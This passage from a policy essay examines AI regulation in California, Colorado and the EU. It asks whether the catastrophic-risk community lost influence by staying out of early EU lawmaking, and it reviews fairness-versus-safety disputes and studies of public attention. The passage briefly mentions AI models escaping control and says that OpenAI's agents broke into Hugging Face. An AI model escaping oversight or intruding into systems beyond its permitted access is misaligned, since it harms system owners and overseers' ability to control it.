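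The best evidence for blocking is Newsom's veto message. He objected that SB 1047 singled out large models regardless of whether anyone used them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. Colorado had adopted this focus on use four months earlier, and it may have made a law on models look badly designed. But Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by the computation used to train them. The bills differed mainly in their cost to developers, which is the likelier reason for the veto.

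There is also little evidence that the early measures helped. Biden's order cited the Blueprint, but its reporting duty for large models did not come from that document. Combining the two subjects may have done some harm, since the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order for imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump would probably have revoked a pure safety order as well. His administration did keep the AI Safety Institute, which tests models, under a new name. The institute's survival supports Leicht's argument in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates should have built institutions first, because binding rules on future dangers impose costs immediately and create organised opponents. He expected those opponents to be more effective the next time California tried to legislate. They failed to stop SB 53 ten months later, though by then its supporters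 were asking for much less.

Colorado passed its bias law 16 months before SB 53 but replaced it before it applied to anyone, much as the EU postponed its high-risk requirements just before they were due. The number of organisations affected probably mattered more than which law passed first. Colorado's original law put duties on banks, landlords, insurers, hospitals and employers as well as software companies, giving many of them a reason to lobby. SB 53 puts its main duties on a handful of very large developers.

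The early bias laws that survived were also hard to attack. San Francisco's ban restricts only the city itself. Illinois added AI to a human rights law that employers already had to follow. Local Law 144 lets employers decide whether it applies to them, so few had reason to fight it.

The safety laws have not yet faced a comparable challenge. The Justice Department claimed that Colorado had compelled companies to speak, and the same claim could be made against a duty to publish a safety framework. SB 53 covers xAI, among other developers.

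## What the early absence cost and how much was recovered

In the United States, laws on bias did little to block laws on catastrophic risk. In Europe a different charge remains, that the catastrophic-risk community had a chance to set the agenda between 2018 and 2021 and gave it up. The argument has five premises:

1. The early EU texts settled matters that latecomers could not easily change.
2. The catastrophic-risk community could have helped to write those texts.
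3. It chose not to.
4. Its help would have changed the texts in ways that matter for catastrophic risk.
5. The rules agreed in 2023 did not make up the difference.

If any of these is false, the community may still have lost something, but "forfeited" is the wrong word for it.

### How well the argument holds up

Three months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, Stix and Maas (2021) argued in *Bridging the Gap* that the opportunity to shape AI policy was shrinking. Charlotte Stix was then coordinating the High-Level Expert Group for the Commission, and Matthijs Maas worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They thought the field was still flexible but would become rigid as officials, companies and the public settled on ways of seeing the problem. They were right about the law's structure, since the AI Act is still mainly a product-safety law with a list of regulated uses.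 They were less right about its subject matter, because negotiators were able to add rules on general-purpose models to that structure two and a half years after the proposal.

The community had chances to take part but was short of people who knew Brussels. Jaan Tallinn had a seat on the expert group, anyone could answer a consultation, and Open Philanthropy had more money than good projects to spend it on.

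The catastrophic risk community chose to stay out of AI lawmaking through 2019, a period when its strategists thought most concrete proposals premature. In 2020, however, two groups of researchers told the Commission that general systems might escape the rules. One common reason for waiting was that future AI or future politics would be too different for early policy work to be useful, but Stix and Maas doubted that many people held this view deeply. The restraint Carrick Flynn had described in 2017 came instead from doubt about which policies would help, and a better forecast of the technology would not have removed that doubt.

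The weakest premise in the argument that early absence mattered is that more participation would have changed the texts. Rights groups are the best available comparison. They had staff in Brussels, documented victims and 62 organisations behind one letter, yet the Commission met none of that letter's demands in full. A handful of researchers concerned about AI systems that did not yet exist would probably not have done better with major demands. More modest requests had better prospects, such as the records of computation that Belfield and colleagues wanted and the 2021 proposal partly included.

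### Seven things early entry might have won

The table takes the last premise item by item. "Recovered" means that the EU now has the thing, whoever put it there.

| Item | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expert seats | Recovered | One seat in 52 did not save the passage on long-term risk in 2019, but the experts who drafted the 2025 code of practice made loss of control one of its four compulsory risks |
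| Legal structure | Probably never attainable | Officials built on product law they already knew, and the much larger rights movement could not move them from it |
| Definitions | Partly recovered | The Act defines general-purpose models by what they can do, but defines serious incidents by the damage, so harmless escapes may go unreported |
| Standards | Partly recovered | The code does the work of standards for models, but companies can decline to sign it, as Meta did |
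| Independent assessment | Partly recovered | Signatories of the code's safety chapter accept outside evaluation, with exceptions; the Act does not require it |
| Timing | Probably never attainable | An article in the first draft could have brought the duties forward by about six months at most |
| Institutional staff | Lost | The Commission began building a team to evaluate models only after the Act, and the team is small |

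Arriving late, the community's supposed mistake, seems to have caused little delay. No part of the Act applied before February 2025, and the duties on model developers began that August. A chapter on general-purpose AI in the first draft might even have delayed those duties, because every plan for regulating it before 2023, including the Future of Life Institute's own, borrowed from the requirements for high-risk systems, which the EU has now postponed. The model rules kept their date partly because, by luck rather than strategy, they had their own chapter and code of practice.

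Independent assessment was held back more by refusal than by a lack of people asking for it. Researchers asked for it in 2020, and the Future of Life Institute asked again in 2022 and 2023. The Commission preferred self-assessment even for hiring software, which fairness researchers had been studying for years.

The early absence probably hurt staffing most. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model months before the EU did. People who can evaluate such models are scarce, and an institution needs time to hire them and learn to use them. Asking for a small research budget or a monitoring team would not have committed anyone to a theory of superintelligence. Even in its deleted passage, the expert group had asked only for research money. A unit that began with GPT-3 in 2021 would have had about five years' practice by the time OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

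The Commission might have rejected this as well, because it wanted to limit new law to problems that officials could clearly identify. But that objection would have been much weaker, since research programmes exist to study problems that nobody has yet clearly identified.

### Three explanations, each for a different gap

The rules could have been missing because nobody asked for them, because someone asked and was refused, or because there was nothing yet to regulate.

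The lack of anything to regulate best explains why the 2021 proposal put no duties on model developers. GPT-3 existed, but there was no agreed test for whether a model was dangerous, so the law could not have required developers to pass one. This does not explain the missing research budget or the limit that stopped the Commission from extending its high-risk list beyond eight areas, because funding research and allowing new areas would not have required evidence of a dangerous model.

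The better explanation for those is that nobody asked, or nobody asked in time. In August 2021, four months after the Commission published its text, Clarke and colleagues proposed deleting the eight-area condition. The 2020 submissions had warned about general systems but had not requested any such power.

Refusal explains only part of the early absence. Fellow experts refused the expert group's deleted passage, and independent assessment was also refused. Refusal is a poor explanation for the absence of the 2020 warning about general systems, because the Commission's report on the consultation left the warning out. Officials may have considered and rejected it, or never noticed it.

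### For and against entering early

The best evidence for early entry comes from Slovenia, whose officials drafted an article on general-purpose AI in the second half of 2021, seven months after the proposal, a year before ChatGPT and without public pressure. If governments could see the gap that soon, the Commission might have seen it in 2020, had someone explained it to officials in person instead of leaving GPT-3 in a footnote. Later negotiators would then have only had to amend an article, which is easier than adding one. Stix and Maas make the related point that existing regulation rarely fits a new problem exactly, but adapting it is often better than waiting for a new law.

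The article might have been bad, though. Slovenia's version put no binding duty on the model developer, and a Commission version could have done the same and been harder to remove.

Opponents of early entry can also point to how often people guessed wrong about the technology. The expert group imagined a general AI that builds its own successors, and Clarke and colleagues worried about MuZero, which learns to play games, as well as GPT-3. If the community had won a computation threshold in 2020, set at GPT-3's level of about 3 × 10^23 operations, the law would now cover models trained with a thirtieth of the computation at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The AI Office would have had to supervise far more developers with the same few evaluators, unless lawmakers had also let the Commission change the threshold.

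Ridicule was also a danger. Even in 2023, sympathetic members of the European Parliament found parts of the pause letter "alarmist". Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, partly because people tend to avoid thinking about death and have a poor grasp of exponential growth. When they tested messages on 1,063 people, they found that concern rose when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

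Interest groups gain influence over the European Commission's agenda mainly by showing that the people they represent support them. The catastrophic-risk community had no such public, and more lobbyists would not have given it one. It could have avoided the ridicule, though, by asking for mundane things, as the 2020 submissions did when they wrote about nuclear plants and personal assistants.

Both sides' evidence supports modest requests, such as a power to add new areas, a research budget and an evaluation team. These would have remained useful even if predictions about the technology had been wrong, whereas a detailed rule for advanced AI written in 2019 probably would not have.

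### The opposite complaint

Many fairness advocates think the real loss came later and fell on them, when catastrophic risk took over the debate after ChatGPT and pushed present harms aside. Some of the specialists interviewed before ChatGPT's release for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* already thought that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and *Big bang, low bar* is partly a reply to it.

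AlgorithmWatch has given the fullest recent version of the complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say their organisation takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to a way of reasoning they find in effective altruism and in longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions.

The reasoning relies on expected value. Suppose a vaccine campaign would certainly save a million people, while a rule on AI would lower the risk of extinction by one in a million. If ten trillion people might live in the future, the AI rule saves ten million lives on average, ten times as many as the vaccine. The gap grows without limit as the assumed number of future people rises. Loi and colleagues reply that the one-in-a-million figure is a guess, because there are no repeated trials of human extinction from which to estimate it,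 and that no number, however large, can outweigh human dignity. They conclude that the two communities remain "structurally at odds" because one side's method is built to override the other's concerns.

This is a good criticism of anyone who sets policy by such a sum, but it describes what happened in Brussels less well. The Future of Life Institute's 2022 papers argued from bias and the burden on small firms, and the Cambridge and Oxford submissions argued from engineering practice, all without relying on a trillion future people.

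The evidence on money and access is also incomplete. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million from Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, but they do not show that any of it would otherwise have gone to fairness groups, as displacement would require. They also note that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, and that Heinrich became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. That is real access, but Congress did not pass a general AI law of either kind.

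Deepak P. (2024), a computer scientist at Queen's University Belfast, attacks the idea of safety itself in *AI Safety*. He gives the example of hiring software that rejects a woman for reasons that correlate with her sex. The software has not crashed, nobody has hacked it, and she cannot complain because she cannot see why it rejected her. If "safe" means that nothing visibly goes wrong, the software is safe. He therefore wants openness about a system's code, training data, objectives and individual decisions, and he finds little of this in the safety debate.

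He then claims that the safety debate had already changed the AI Act. He observes that "safety" in the April 2021 draft mostly meant the safety of people. In December 2023 the European Parliament announced a deal to ensure that "AI in Europe is safe", which he reads as a shift from protecting people to certifying machines. But he is comparing a legal text with a press release. The final law kept the high-risk requirements, including the data checks for bias, and added assessments of fundamental rights.

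Other evidence for displacement is stronger. The final Act dropped the general duty to act against bias in training data that the Parliament had proposed. The code of practice required model providers to assess the risk of loss of control but not of discrimination. The EU also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the rules for general-purpose models.

In two of these cases, the most obvious explanation is pressure from governments and companies rather than from safety advocates. France, Germany and Italy wanted to weaken the rules on foundation models in general, and companies asked for a pause in both sets of duties. The code is the hardest case to explain this way, because its drafters had to choose which risks every signatory would examine, and their choice favoured one community's concerns.

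### What the studies of attention measured

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some participants saw five news headlines, with opening paragraphs, about AI as an existential threat. Others saw headlines about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the result. Participants then rated AI's potential effects by whether AI could cause them, how likely they were and how serious they would be.

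The table gives the effect of the existential headlines, as the change in the average rating.

| Rating | February 2024, 3,000 people in the US | May 2024, 3,000 people in the US and UK | June 2024, 4,800 people in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | Not comparable | +0.25* |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | Not comparable | +0.12 |
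| Seriousness of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The asterisks mark results that remain significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, about three or four would look significant by chance. Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction claim. It just misses the corrected threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment.

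*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, written from the catastrophic-risk side, took the study as proof that the claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because the experiments measured what people thought just after reading five headlines. They support no more than what Hoes told the University of Zurich, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open, and the complaint in Brussels is about those questions.

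Newspapers are somewhat closer to politics. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched Swedish opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Three researchers divided them up and classified each by its main argument, putting 11 under long-term risk, 31 under short-term risk and 32 under neither. After ChatGPT's release, pieces on short-term risk increased more than pieces on long-term risk, so extinction was not crowding out discrimination and job losses on these pages.

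The sample is small, it covers one country, and the coders split the texts between them, so there was little check on their judgment. Some short-term pieces may also owe their existence to the long-term debate. One, by a co-author of the study, has a title that translates roughly as "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". (The other coders handled it.)

The Swedish results are also relevant to early entry, because no politician, campaign group or computer scientist wrote any of the 11 long-term pieces. An official in Stockholm deciding whether to take a submission on loss of control seriously would probably have asked a computer scientist.

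In *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) examined eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. They used software to group the documents' sentences by meaning, which produced 227 groups. About 14% of the groups were too muddled to interpret, and experts sorted the rest into 100 themes. Over time, the emphasis moved from ethics towards enforcement, and attention to the environment and the future of work faded.

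Some shift from ethics to enforcement was bound to happen, because the four early documents were voluntary guidance and most of the later ones explain or contain binding law, though a fairness advocate could read the change as displacement. The environment had also lost ground before the pause letter, when the Commission left it to voluntary codes in April 2021. Discrimination and biometrics are still among the main themes of the Act itself, and surveillance, profiling and workers' rights are prominent in the guidelines on banned practices. The two documents on general-purpose models account for only 19 of the 151 groups in the later texts. Group counts depend partly on length, so this is a rough measure, but it suggests that most of the EU's rule-writing still concerns the subjects fairness advocates raised.

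### The 2021 proposal for cooperation

Stix and Maas wanted the two communities to stop arguing about whose concerns mattered more and agree on particular policies. They borrowed a term from constitutional law, "incompletely theorized agreement", for cases where people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Their examples include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They argued that such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute will not end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

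They supported this with two historical cases. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals, won over American officials and helped prepare the ground for the 1972 treaty. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in 2003 and, by their account, missed a chance to shape policy. The cases are few and selected to fit the argument, but it is reasonable to worry that legislators who watch two groups of experts attack each other may conclude that both are lobbies.

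The paper suggested four areas for cooperation on AI: norms for publishing risky research, military uses, disinformation, and protecting people's political autonomy from manipulation. It did not list general-purpose models.

It also warned that an agreement might break as soon as a new question came up, or might cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Its third warning was that an agreement might amount to vague principles that let everyone feel they had agreed, which is true of several AI ethics codes.

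Something similar happened two years later, when people from both communities signed the April 2023 brief on general-purpose AI. They agreed that developers should carry duties, but for different reasons, and the quarrel between the communities was as bad as ever. Timnit Gebru, one of the brief's lead authors, had just answered the pause letter with a joint statement calling for attention to concrete short-term harms, as Bruinsma and colleagues recount.

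What happened in 2023 was a limited example of what Stix and Maas had in mind. The fairness side had written the text, no safety organisation signed it in its own name, and the two communities still disagreed about testing.

Legislators came closer than the advocates did. Recital 110 of the Act lists discrimination alongside loss of control, without ranking them or explaining what they have in common. When the drafters of the code had to choose, they dropped discrimination. The first of the three warnings had come true, because the communities had agreed that developers owed duties but not on what to test for if time and staff were short.

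### What people in each community say now

Carrick Flynn no longer endorses his 2017 account of why the community should hold back. Jess Whittlestone, who worked on the 2021 Cambridge submission and is now at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, gives nearly the opposite advice. She wrote *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* after the Paris summit of early 2025, where the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. She argues that political interest will rise and fall, so advocates should draft rules now that no government would yet pass and have them ready when interest returns. The community had almost no such drafts to offer in 2019 and 2020.

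She also recommends policies that reduce AI risk and serve a purpose governments already have, such as preparing for cyberattacks. She says the policies must really serve that purpose and warns against introducing safety rules under false pretences, which is much what critics suspect safety advocates of doing.

On the fairness side, Loi and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that genuine dialogue is impossible while longtermist methods dominate. Their examples of undue influence date from 2022 onwards, so their complaint is about the years after the Commission's first draft. They are willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods, provided that justice and autonomy are not neglected. AlgorithmWatch's contributions include tools for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but the Act will not require such assessments until December 2027.
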